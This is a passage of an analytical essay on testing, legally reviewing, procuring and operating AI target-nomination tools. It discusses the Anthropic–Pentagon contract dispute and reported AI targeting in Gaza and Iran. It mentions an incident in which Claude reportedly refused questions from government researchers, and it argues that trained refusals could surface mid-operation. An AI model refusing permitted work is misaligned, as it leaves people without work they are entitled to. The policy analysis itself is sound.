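An army can get much of the benefit of field experience without letting an untested tool influence any strike. For the first two months, the ministry could run the tool on live video while the existing staff hunt for launchers as usual. A separate group of trained reviewers would examine the tool's nominations, but nothing they approved would go to the commander. Afterwards, the testers would compare the reviewers' decisions with what the staff found and later footage showed. The trial would use current data on the real enemy, and a wrong nomination would not kill anyone. However, the trial would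 need extra reviewers, which an army at war may not have, and reviewers who know that their decisions have no effect may take less care.

The ministry also has to decide what happens when the trial group spots a launcher that everyone else has missed, because no officer will keep quiet while its crew prepares to fire. A workable rule would let the group report only the location, so that the regular analysts have to identify the object themselves from the original video.

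## Legal review, procurement and the decision to field

After the trial, somebody has to decide whether the army may use the tool against real targets. In the invented ministry, a purchasing officer can refuse to sign a contract that lacks audit rights, a military lawyer can advise that the army could not use the tool lawfully, and the head of testing can refuse to pass it. The minister can reject the tool for any reason. By then the army has trained its reviewers and paid for the trial, so rejecting the tool costs far more than it would have during planning.

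### Article 36 step by step

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't specify who should do this, how, or whether anyone else may see the result. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

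A reviewing lawyer usually works through these questions:

1. Is it a weapon, means or method of warfare? The protocol defines none of these terms. Lawyers generally call the thing that does the harm a weapon, count the equipment used to attack with it as means, and treat the way an army fights as a method.
2. Is it new to this state? A second-hand missile is new to the army that has just bought it.
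3. Does a treaty that binds the state ban it outright, as treaties ban blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines?
4. Would it cause unnecessary suffering, or is it impossible to aim at a specific military objective?
5. Can the army obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions when it uses the weapon as planned, in the places where it expects to fight?

The review covers a weapon's normal and expected use. The lawyer does not have to reject an otherwise lawful rifle because a soldier could murder a prisoner with it. When lawyers review software that finds targets, they spend most of their effort on the last question.

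### Whether advisory software counts

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes that some military AI may fall outside Article 36 because it is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. The ministry's supplier would probably argue that this applies to its tool, because the tool hurts nobody and armies don't send maps or binoculars for legal review.

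Unlike binoculars, the tool proposes targets, so it determines which trucks the commander will consider at all. An army that used to examine 20 possible targets a day and now examines 600 has arguably changed its method of warfare. If the lawyer reviews only the missile, it will pass as it did ten years ago, and nobody will have examined how the army now chooses where to send it. The ministry can avoid the argument over definitions by reviewing any software that nominates targets, whether or not the treaty requires it. Otherwise, the supplier has a good reason to call its product an "information dashboard" to avoid review.

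### What the lawyer needs to see

A lawyer needs more than the supplier's sales material to carry out the legal review. The file should contain the minister's decision on permitted uses, the signed target criteria, and the results of tests with real reviewers, including the errors that affected particular groups. It should also describe the weapons the army will use against nominated targets and the conditions in which the sensors fail.

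Tests show only part of how the tool will behave, so the lawyer has to ask whether the trials resemble the planned use. For example, if the testers filmed the roads at harvest time, they have little evidence of how the tool will perform in snow.

An honest legal opinion will often be conditional. It might approve the tool only for vehicles and buildings around the town, in daylight, with no more than 60 nominations per reviewer per shift. Each condition has to become an order or a limit in the software, because a night shift that never sees the opinion won't know the tool was approved only for daylight.

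Most states keep their legal reviews secret, and the reviewing lawyer works for the government that wants the system. Goussac and Boulanin describe reviews as a way to build confidence between states, but reviews can hardly do that if other states know nothing about them. A ministry could at least publish its procedure and the number of systems it has refused or restricted.

### When an update needs a new review

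The word "new" is little help in deciding when software that changes every month needs another legal review. Lawyers don't need to review a corrected spelling mistake, but they certainly need to review a model that starts to nominate people as targets. For changes in between, the lawyer can list the facts the legal opinion depends on, such as the types of target, the area, the error rates and the reviewers' workload. The review reopens if an update changes any of these beyond a stated margin.

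The margin has to be measured from the version the lawyer last reviewed. If the ministry allows wrong flags to rise by up to 10% before a new review, but compares each update only with the one before it, ten updates that each add 5% would all pass. Together they would raise the number of wrong flags by 63%, from roughly 80 trucks in the earlier example to about 130.

### American, British and Ukrainian rules

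The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The version of 25 January 2023, which Goussac and Boulanin still treated as the governing text in February 2026, requires "rigorous" verification and realistic testing. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including human-supervised defences against missile salvoes, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that sets no minimum level.

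The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a separate tool that only nominates targets seems to fall outside it. It is also department policy rather than statute, so the board that the January 2026 AI strategy set up to waive non-statutory requirements could presumably waive parts of it. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how the existing guidance works under such compressed timetables.

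Britain's JSP 936, a defence ministry directive (version 1.1, November 2024), has a wider scope. It applies to every defence project that includes AI, so it would cover the invented tool. Each command has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that the right processes exist, which is a less definite check than the American requirement for named officials to approve each weapon. A British policy of 2022 calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase on human judgement.

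In November 2025 the British ministry began a pilot to test AI models against its own benchmarks. Its procurement model limits digital programmes to three years and favours fielding a "minimum deployable capability" early and improving it later. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the procurement model doesn't specify how the commitment to responsible AI fits in. For a targeting tool, the minimum capability would have to include the safeguards, because a stop function added in the second release can't protect people while the first is in use.

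Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, has made military purchasing much faster. Through Brave1, a state platform launched in 2023, military units can choose from more than 1,000 products and buy them directly. Products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review before they receive funding or go on sale, but few details are public. The digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulation of military AI, which is understandable in wartime. Legal oversight is weakest after the sale, because a unit that adapts a drone's software in a workshop may be using something that no lawyer has seen.

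### Terms that make the requirements enforceable

Few suppliers will rebuild a finished product to satisfy a principle in a policy document, but they will if payment depends on it. Goussac and Boulanin regard contracting as a critical stage because the contract settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for failures. They also warn that demanding assurances from a supplier is different from checking them. To check them, a ministry needs its own experts or a trusted outside laboratory, which the supplier should not choose.

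The ministry's contract should give its inspectors access to the training records and to a sealed copy of every model version the army has used. Suppliers will object that these are trade secrets, often with good reason. Inspectors could examine the material on the supplier's premises, or an independent body could hold the copies and release them after a suspected wrongful strike. A promise of access "on reasonable request" is much weaker, because the supplier will decide what is reasonable. Audit rights should extend to subcontractors, who may have labelled most of the images.

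Acceptance tests work best when payment depends on them. The ministry could withhold 40% of the price until the tool passes the tests in the specification, run with the ministry's own data and reviewers. It should avoid paying per nomination, which would reward the supplier for nominating more targets.

Updates need particular care when a supplier sells AI as a continuing service. Goussac and Boulanin observe that this arrangement undermines ordinary testing's assumption that there is a finished product to test. The contract should therefore include the specification's ban on unapproved updates and require the supplier to keep the old version running for, say, a year. Otherwise the supplier could retire the tested version, and the army would have to use an untested one or go without.

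Finally, the ministry needs the right to stop using the tool at once, without a penalty, and to take its data with it. Under a contract with a five-year minimum payment, the ministry could still legally stop using the tool, but officials who would have to explain the wasted money may find reasons to keep using it.

A small country may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large company. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. A company would find it harder to refuse several small buyers that had published the same list. Working closely with suppliers can help a ministry find out whether it needs AI at all, but it also gives suppliers a chance to write the requirements.

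### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contracts can restrict the buyer too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how two such restrictions led to a public dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. The company's usage policy for defence work allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

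Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also believed that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and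 barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 3 March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

Michael had set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo the day before. He argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an operational veto, that the company had become hostile, and that it could disable or alter the model during a war. He complained that its leaders had questioned the use of its technology during active operations, and wrote that the company had claimed an approval role in operations. In a later declaration, he traced that claim to a December meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception.

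Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot see the department's prompts or change a model after delivery, and the government did not rebut this. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection to the questioned operation.

On 27 August the California court ruled largely for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. It also held that 10 U.S.C. § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an "adversary", and that stubborn bargaining doesn't make a supplier an adversary. The court noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say "we are very close here". It accepted that the department is free to choose its suppliers.

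The government won the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute covers risks from "any person" and that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also found that the designation arose from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unconnected to its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, too, required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

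By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court considered it enough that the company trains the model and could supply updates. The court also relied on an incident in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. According to the California court, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. According to Steptoe, the appeals court also accepted evidence that Anthropic had asserted a potential operation would break its terms, whereas the California court found only that an unnamed executive had "questioned" one.

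On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. The California injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force, so National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating that one as binding.

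### Should suppliers limit what an elected government may do?

The main argument against supplier limits, and a serious one, is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling a critical system while keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what capabilities they have.

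Suppose the ministry's supplier, for humane reasons, bans any use of its tool "near schools". If a launcher beside an empty school starts firing at a hospital, the duty officer has to ask the company's lawyers what "near" means. An army with ten suppliers might have ten such policies. A model trained to refuse certain requests could cause more trouble than a written policy, since nobody may discover the refusal until the middle of an operation. Acceptance tests should look for such refusals.

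On the other side, suppliers often know best where their products fail, and they can set limits on their use without taking control of military operations. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former national security officials argued that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. A contract term allowing "all lawful uses" also leaves the buyer to decide what is lawful, often in secret and under laws that predate the technology.

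Of Anthropic's two restrictions, the one on autonomous warfare rests largely on a claim about reliability, which a government could test and perhaps refute. The one on surveillance depends more on a view of what a democracy should do with AI. A legislature is the right body to settle that question, but until it does, a company doesn't have to sell its help with surveillance.

A ministry should accept a supplier's limits only if they are written down before it signs and the supplier cannot change or interpret them alone during an operation. If it finds those limits unacceptable, it should buy elsewhere. The supplier can still refuse to sell, which matters most when only one company makes what the army needs.

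Suppliers' limits do little to protect the people an army might attack. Anthropic's existed only in a contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the department used Claude. They also did not cover decision support, and US forces reportedly used Claude to help choose targets in Iran. A tool that scored the mechanic's phone calls and sent his name to a commander would have broken neither restriction, because he is not an American and a person would have approved the strike.

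### The approval checklist

The checklist below is an invented example for the ministry's tool. One blocking failure stops fielding, however good the other answers are, because a good test report can't make up for a stop order that never reaches the crew. Officials may set a deadline for fixing non-blocking faults. A minister could rewrite the checklist under pressure, so any change should go in writing to the parliamentary defence committee before the tool enters service.

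| Question | Evidence | Who can refuse | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the minister defined what the army may use the tool for? | Signed decision | Minister | Block |
| Is the expected use lawful, and has every legal condition become an order or a software limit? | Legal opinion on this version; copies of the orders | Legal adviser | Block |
| Did this exact version pass its tests in conditions like those expected? | Test report less than 90 days old | Head of testing | Block |
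| Do trained reviewers catch enough seeded errors at the planned workload? | Results from full shifts | Head of testing | Block, or lower the workload and retest |
| Are the error rates known and acceptable for each group likely to be affected? | Results by group and district | Head of testing | Block in the districts concerned |
| Can reviewers open the original evidence and reject a nomination without penalty? | Inspection; private interviews | Inspectorate | Block |
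| Does a withdrawn nomination reach every crew in time? | Exercise with jamming | Commander | Block |
| Can an investigator reconstruct each decision? | Trial reconstruction from the log | Inspectorate | Block |
| Can the ministry inspect the model, refuse updates and stop use? | Signed contract | Purchasing officer | Block |
| Are the supplier's limits written, fixed and compatible with the planned use? | Contract; tests for refusals | Purchasing officer | Block |
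| Can the unit still find targets without the tool? | Six-hour exercise | Commander | Field only if the old analysis team stays in place |
| Are the manuals complete and minor screen faults fixed? | User reports | Head of testing | Field, with a repair date, if the faults did not affect reviewers' decisions in tests |

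## Rules for use in operations

Passing the checklist lets the army use the tool, but the approval covers a whole district for months. A brigade that starts using the tool outside the town also needs a much narrower order on what it may nominate that week, and a procedure for reviewers to follow for each nomination.

### What the commander fixes first

Armies already have documents that could include these limits. In a parliamentary answer about munitions with an automatic mode, Britain's Ministry of Defence said that the targeting process, not the weapon, takes distinction, proportionality and precautions into account. That process includes rules of engagement and a targeting directive for each theatre of war. A directive for a whole theatre is too broad for a tool tested for only one town. The AutoPractices Project advises armed forces to use AI, as far as possible, only in the circumstances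 and places they anticipated, so the commander's order should limit the tool to the conditions its tests covered.

The order below is invented, like the brigade.

| What the commander fixes | Example | How a unit could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Truck-mounted launchers and buildings that meet the signed criterion; no people | Calling a garage a "launcher support site" |
| Area | A mapped zone of 40 square kilometres that leaves out the hospital, the market and a camp for displaced families | Extending the zone one road at a time |
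| Duration | Three days, in daylight only | Renewing the order without rereading it |
| Number of attacks | Six a day, with no more than two awaiting damage assessment | Counting a row of buildings as one attack |
| Authority to approve | The brigade commander or one named deputy | Lending the commander's password to a duty officer |
| Authority to stop | Any reviewer, commander, legal adviser or member of the firing crew; only the commander's superior can restart the tool | Pressing whoever stopped it to "reconsider" |
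| Conditions that suspend use | Live video fails for ten minutes, a strike hits the wrong object, a crew does not acknowledge a stop order, or nominations double in a day | Recording the wrong object as a military one |

The limit on unassessed attacks matters more than the daily total, because under it the brigade can repeat a mistake only once before somebody has to look at the footage.

The suspension conditions work best if they apply automatically. A commander who has to decide during a battle whether one bad strike justifies suspending the tool will usually keep using it. An officer outside the operations staff should watch for these conditions, because the people who rely on the tool have the most reason to overlook them.

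The exclusions apply only to the tool. If the armed group discovers the excluded places and parks its launchers there, analysts can still find a launcher beside the hospital by ordinary means, and the commander can still consider whether the law permits an attack. This is somewhat slower, but the brigade should take more time in those places anyway.

When a munition finds launchers on its own, nobody reviews each target, so the commander should set much tighter limits on where and how long it can operate, and allow only one attack per launch.

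### Reviewing one nomination

Suppose the tool flags a truck in a farmyard at 14:10. The truck has long tubes on its bed, half covered by a tarpaulin, and could be a launcher or a well-drilling rig. The times below are illustrative, and the first seven steps take 45 minutes in total.

1. **Read the source evidence (10 minutes).** The reviewer opens the original video before the screen that shows the software's confidence and its arguments.
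2. **Record an independent judgement (3 minutes).** She writes "probably a launcher, six tubes, but could be a drilling rig". She can add to this entry later but not change it.
3. **Seek contrary evidence (10 minutes).** She reads what the software found against the nomination, then looks for more herself. If the truck is a rig, it should have drilled somewhere recently. The video instead shows it at the launch site at dawn, with its tubes raised.
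4. **Confirm present status (5 minutes).** The picture is 25 minutes old, so she asks for a new one. The truck is still there and two men are loading it. Neither is wounded or trying to surrender.
5. **Assess civilian harm (8 minutes).** A woman and three children went into a farmhouse 60 metres away at noon and have not come out. Nobody has observed the inside of the barn.
6. **Consider alternatives (4 minutes).** The truck has left by the same empty road after each of its last three launches. The commander could attack it there, or use a smaller weapon.
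7. **State reasons (5 minutes).** She writes in plain words what the object is, who is near it and what speaks against an attack. She recommends striking on the road and not in the yard.
8. **Recheck before attack.** Just before firing, the crew compares the live picture with her description. If a tractor has pulled up behind the truck, or the men have raised their hands, the crew holds fire.

The software's 60-minute limit on approval leaves the commander 15 minutes to judge proportionality. The commander can approve an attack within that time and carry it out later, when the truck reaches the road. The AutoPractices Project calls slowing down in this way "tactical patience". The men may fire from the yard during the wait, and the commander has to weigh that risk against the danger to the family.

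Watching the original video, committing to an identification and looking for contrary evidence protect the reviewer's judgement, and would be just as useful if the target were an empty bridge. The checks on present status, civilian harm and alternatives keep the reviewer's attention on the people there, because they require the reviewer to ask who is present, what they are doing now and whether the attack has to endanger them. These people include the two men loading the launcher, who are lawful targets at 14:40 but may have surrendered by 14:50. The written reasons and the final check serve both purposes.

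A hurried reviewer can complete all eight steps without thinking about the case, for instance by copying the software's wording into the box for her own judgement. Most of Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot even after recording their own judgement first, but the reviewer in the farmyard case has the video from dawn to support her answer.

### Two reviewers and 400 nominations

Two reviewers on 12-hour shifts have 1,440 minutes between them, enough to review 32 nominations at 45 minutes each if they take no breaks. If the tool produces 400 nominations in that time and the brigade insists on reviewing them all, each gets 3.6 minutes. That is enough time to open the video but not to trace a truck's movements back to dawn, though it is far longer than the roughly 20 seconds described in reports from Gaza cited by Human Rights Watch. Even the limit of 60 nominations per shift in the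 invented legal opinion would allow only 12 minutes each, so the brigade has to set a lower one.

The brigade could add reviewers. At 45 minutes each, 400 nominations a day would take 300 hours to review, which would require 30 people working 12-hour shifts with two hours for meals, rest and handovers. The commander would then have too many decisions to make. If the reviewers recommend half of the nominations and the commander spends 15 minutes on each, the decisions would take 50 hours a day. The brigade would need five people with authority to approve strikes, and all five might fail to notice that together they had approved nine attacks on the same street.

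Cutting the number of nominations takes fewer resources. The commander can narrow the area or the target types, or raise the threshold. If the commander does nothing, 368 nominations a day will lapse unread, because the design forbids default approval. That is safe for civilians, but someone still has to choose which 32 to read. The commander should set the priorities, for example by putting trucks near a recent launch first, because reviewers who take the highest scores first leave the army's priorities to the software. A very high number of nominations is also a warning sign. If an armed group has only 20 launchers, most of 400 nominations in a day must be repeats, buildings or mistakes.

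With 15-minute checks, the two reviewers could get through 96 nominations, but they would probably skip the search for contrary evidence and the fresh picture, which take the most effort. A short check is safer when it can only reject. If the reviewers spend two minutes on each of the 400 nominations to weed out obvious milk tankers, they use 800 minutes and have 640 left, enough for 14 full reviews. That is fewer than half as many full reviews as they could do without sorting, and they will reject some real launchers by mistake.

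Human Rights Watch asks states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within the cognitive capacities of its users. For this brigade, that means at most 32 nominations a day. The commander should first reduce nominations to about that number, and raise it only as trained reviewers and commanders become available.

### Minimum times, caps, quotas and second reviewers

**A minimum review time** stops reviewers from rubber-stamping a nomination as soon as they open it. The software could lock the approval button for the first 20 minutes but let reviewers reject a nomination at once. Reviewers can evade the rule by opening a file and leaving, or by opening five files so that all five clocks run together. The software should therefore allow only one open file at a time and stop the clock when nobody is using the evidence. These measures still can't ensure that reviewers read the evidence,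 and reviewers may come to treat 20 minutes as the normal time for a hard case.

**A cap on approvals** limits the pace of killing regardless of how many reviewers the army has. The invented order's limit of six attacks a day is such a cap. Six could be dangerously few on a day when the enemy brings up nine launchers, so the commander's superior needs the power to lift the cap for that day, in writing. Units can evade a cap by bundling several buildings into one approval or by sending nominations to a neighbouring brigade that has approvals to spare. Staff may also treat the cap as a quota and, having approved four attacks by late afternoon, start looking for two more.

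**A ban on strike quotas** is hard to enforce because officers can usually set a quota without using the word. A general can ask every morning why the brigade struck only three targets, or show units' totals side by side on a chart. Inspectors should therefore read briefing slides and performance reports as well as orders. Counting the targets that reviewers correctly reject would create another quota, and reviewers would start rejecting real launchers to meet it. Judging reviewers on a sample of their written reasons is better, although it takes an experienced officer's time.

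**A second reviewer** can catch what the first one missed. The AutoPractices Project lists review by multiple operators among the ways people can intervene. A second review halves the brigade's capacity to 16 nominations a day, which tempts the second reviewer to read the first one's answer and agree. The software can hide that answer, but reviewers at neighbouring desks can still talk. A junior officer paired with a major may also be reluctant to disagree. The brigade can seat the two apart, change the pairs often and block approval whenever they differ. Both reviewers will still miss the drilling rig if they took the same course and it didn't cover drilling rigs.

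### Project ASGARD

These rules slow an army down at a time when many armies are spending heavily to go faster. The British Army's Project ASGARD is a network that links sensors, headquarters and weapons. Its promoters say it cuts the targeting cycle from hours to minutes. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, the ministry awarded contracts in January 2025 and the army had a prototype in Estonia four months later.

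*British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* (Rozouvan) gives the order as sense, identify, weapon, decide, effect. Software helps to identify and prioritise targets, then suggests weapons to use against them. By the time a person decides, the screen presumably shows a target, its priority and a weapon. This order suits an operator in a hurry, but it means the software suggests how to attack before a person has decided whether to.

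In 2026 the head of the army, General Sir Roly Walker, made larger claims, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului nostru*. He told a London conference that planning for a corps, a force of tens of thousands of soldiers, had fallen from 72 hours to one. He also said that ASGARD would let a corps strike up to ten times as many targets in a day, limited only by its ammunition. In November 2026, *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reported that ground robots had sent targets into the network during an exercise in Kenya. The robots' manufacturer, ARX Robotics, claims that this made the process ten times faster.

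None of these figures shows how long a person spends checking a target, and that time matters a great deal. Suppose the old process took four hours, with 45 minutes for review and the rest for relaying messages, retyping coordinates and finding a free gun. If the network cuts the other work to five minutes, the army can strike in 50 minutes without shortening the review. To strike in ten minutes, it has to cut the review by at least 35 minutes. And if a corps strikes ten times as many targets with the same number of reviewers, each target gets a tenth of the review time. Some of Walker's 71 hours could be used for checking.

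The British Ministry of Defence (2026) told Parliament in February that using AI in targeting does not reduce the need for robust human judgement. But Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) quotes a government policy paper which warned that real-time human supervision "may act as an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, says that a person remains involved in the ASGARD system's decisions but that officials suggested this could change. It cites a newspaper report that the system can technically run without human oversight.

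Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that 26 companies received four-year contracts in January 2026, under a framework that concentrates on the "Decide" stage, where people make the decisions. Software at that stage could give a commander a clearer picture of who is in a targeted building, or it could just ask for approval sooner. A buyer could find out which by requiring the companies to report how long reviews take and how many errors they catch, along with the speed of the whole process.

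### Haste that an army chooses

Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't excuse missed precautions by pointing to haste it chose. This argument depends on what "feasible" means. Treaties on conventional weapons define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An attacker under fire therefore need not check as much as one who is safe. Human Rights Watch accepts this but says the word is "not infinitely elastic".

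The law gives this argument some support, because the duty to take precautions also covers the choice of means and methods of attack. In the invented brigade, a reviewer who approves a strike on a drilling rig after 3.6 minutes may have done everything feasible for her, but the brigade has not, because its commander could have accepted fewer than 400 nominations for two reviewers. So an investigator should examine the decision that set the workload as well as the decision to approve the strike.

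Air defence is the strongest argument against requiring a long review before every use of force. A missile that appears 15 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second will hit it in 50 seconds, which leaves the crew no time for a 45-minute review. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces this kind of automation back to the 1960s, when navies feared that existing defences could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles. She cites an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems, and finds that operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force. The attacker imposes this time limit, and the target is usually an uncrewed machine.

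But haste is dangerous even when it is justified. Bode describes operators who have little to do until they suddenly have to make a decision, and who may not understand what the system is doing. She regards such problems as factors in the failures she studied, including the shooting down of airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020. When there is no time to review a target, people have to make more decisions beforehand, such as which airspace to close to civilian flights and when to switch on the automatic mode. The argument for speed in air defence doesn't apply to attacking a flat that has served as a command post for a month.

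Most of the disputed cases lie between the missile and the flat. A launcher about to fire on a hospital is as urgent as the missile. If a launcher is driving away, the army mainly risks losing a chance to destroy it, although the launcher may kill people tomorrow. Armies add that a fast enemy makes them hurry all the time. Hepworth and colleagues write of a tension between the desire for oversight and the need to "out-decide an adversary", and Walker wants a British corps to be able to do what a Ukrainian one does today. If the other side's artillery can answer within five minutes, a gun crew that waits an hour for approval may not survive, so an army doesn't always choose a fast method freely. This justifies removing delays and moving the guns more often, but not skipping a check that the army had time to make.

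A commander needs a simpler test than a theory of who caused the hurry. It could be whether the missing check would have taken so long that an attack would have killed someone in the meantime. The brigade's order could say:

> If an enemy attack is under way or about to begin, the commander may approve a strike on its source after a shortened review. A reviewer shall still identify the object from original images. Someone shall still check who is near it, and check again just before the crew fires. The record shall name the threat and every step the staff left out. The legal adviser shall examine each such strike within 24 hours.

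A unit can avoid the full review by describing every launcher as "about to fire", a claim it can nearly always defend. The brigade should therefore track the share of approvals that use the shortened review, and an outside officer should investigate if it passes, say, one in ten. The officer can compare the records with the video to see whether the launchers had their tubes raised. A high share shouldn't suspend the tool automatically, because almost every approval will be urgent during a real bombardment.

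## Gaza and Iran measured against the standards

The reviewer in the farmyard example took 45 minutes to check one truck. Early in the war in Gaza, an Israeli intelligence officer spent about 20 seconds on each person marked for bombing, according to an investigation quoted in Longreads (2024). In February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that software had cut much of the preparation from hours to several minutes. In both wars people reportedly still approved the strikes, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the software.

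Neither government has published much about how it uses these tools. Most of the detail comes from anonymous officers and officials, so it matters who made each claim and whether anyone has confirmed it.

### Lavender, Gospel and the other Gaza tools

The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call first reported on Lavender on 3 April 2024 and shared their sources' accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). The sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets, according to the extract on Progressive Hub. They are good witnesses to their own work, but the six may not know how other units behaved, and outsiders cannot check their accounts.

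+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* describes a system of the same name that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. The sources said that the system marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to check thoroughly why the software had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

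Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings and other fixed targets. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report in which a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged Gospel and in 2023 presented it as a way to produce targets quickly. A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly monitored people marked by Lavender and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families.

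Human Rights Watch examined these three and a fourth tool, which estimated how many civilians were in an area before an attack. According to WAFA's *Israeli military’s digital tools risk civilian harm, says Human Rights Watch* (2024), the other three were used to tell soldiers when to attack and to help determine whether a person or a building was civilian. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that all four relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This is an outsider's judgement, because the military had not answered the detailed questions the organisation sent in May 2024.

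### The reported figures and Israel's reply

The officer who described the 20-second checks reported using them mainly to make sure the target was male. The officer also said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". Staff reportedly checked several hundred names by hand for links to Hamas and found an error rate of about 10%, a figure repeated in Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI Systems and Munitions in Gaza*, a summary of the coverage.

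The sources quoted by Nordot said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-level Hamas member and authorised as many as 100 in an attack on a commander, as when it flattened an apartment block on 31 October 2023.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that it weighs the expected civilian harm for each.

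These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they did under pressure. If the people using a database have 20 seconds per name, they are in practice using it as a target list. Logs of what analysts opened, and for how long, could settle much of the dispute, but the military has not released them.

If the officers are right, the review did not follow most of the example procedure. Checking that the target is male catches very few mistakes, since most civilian men would pass. If the 10% rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true number may be higher, since members who never fought would have passed a manual check for links to Hamas.

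Reviewing 37,000 names properly, at 45 minutes each, would have taken 27,750 hours, or about 2,300 twelve-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, the review takes about 206 hours. The ambition to remove this work predated the war. A book by the head of an Israeli intelligence unit, published under a pseudonym, had described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean research institute, also raises the concern that the army did not assess strikes afterwards to improve its use of the tools. If so, the army would not have learned from mistaken strikes how to avoid later ones.

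The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* cites a UN figure of at least 64,656 Palestinians killed since October 2023, more than 18,000 of them children. Nobody has publicly established which of them died in attacks on targets that Israel's AI tools proposed. Human Rights Watch (2024) called for impartial investigations into whether, and how far, the tools contributed to unlawful deaths.

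### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The main US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and ended with a ceasefire in April. Smaller strikes continued into November, according to The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026).

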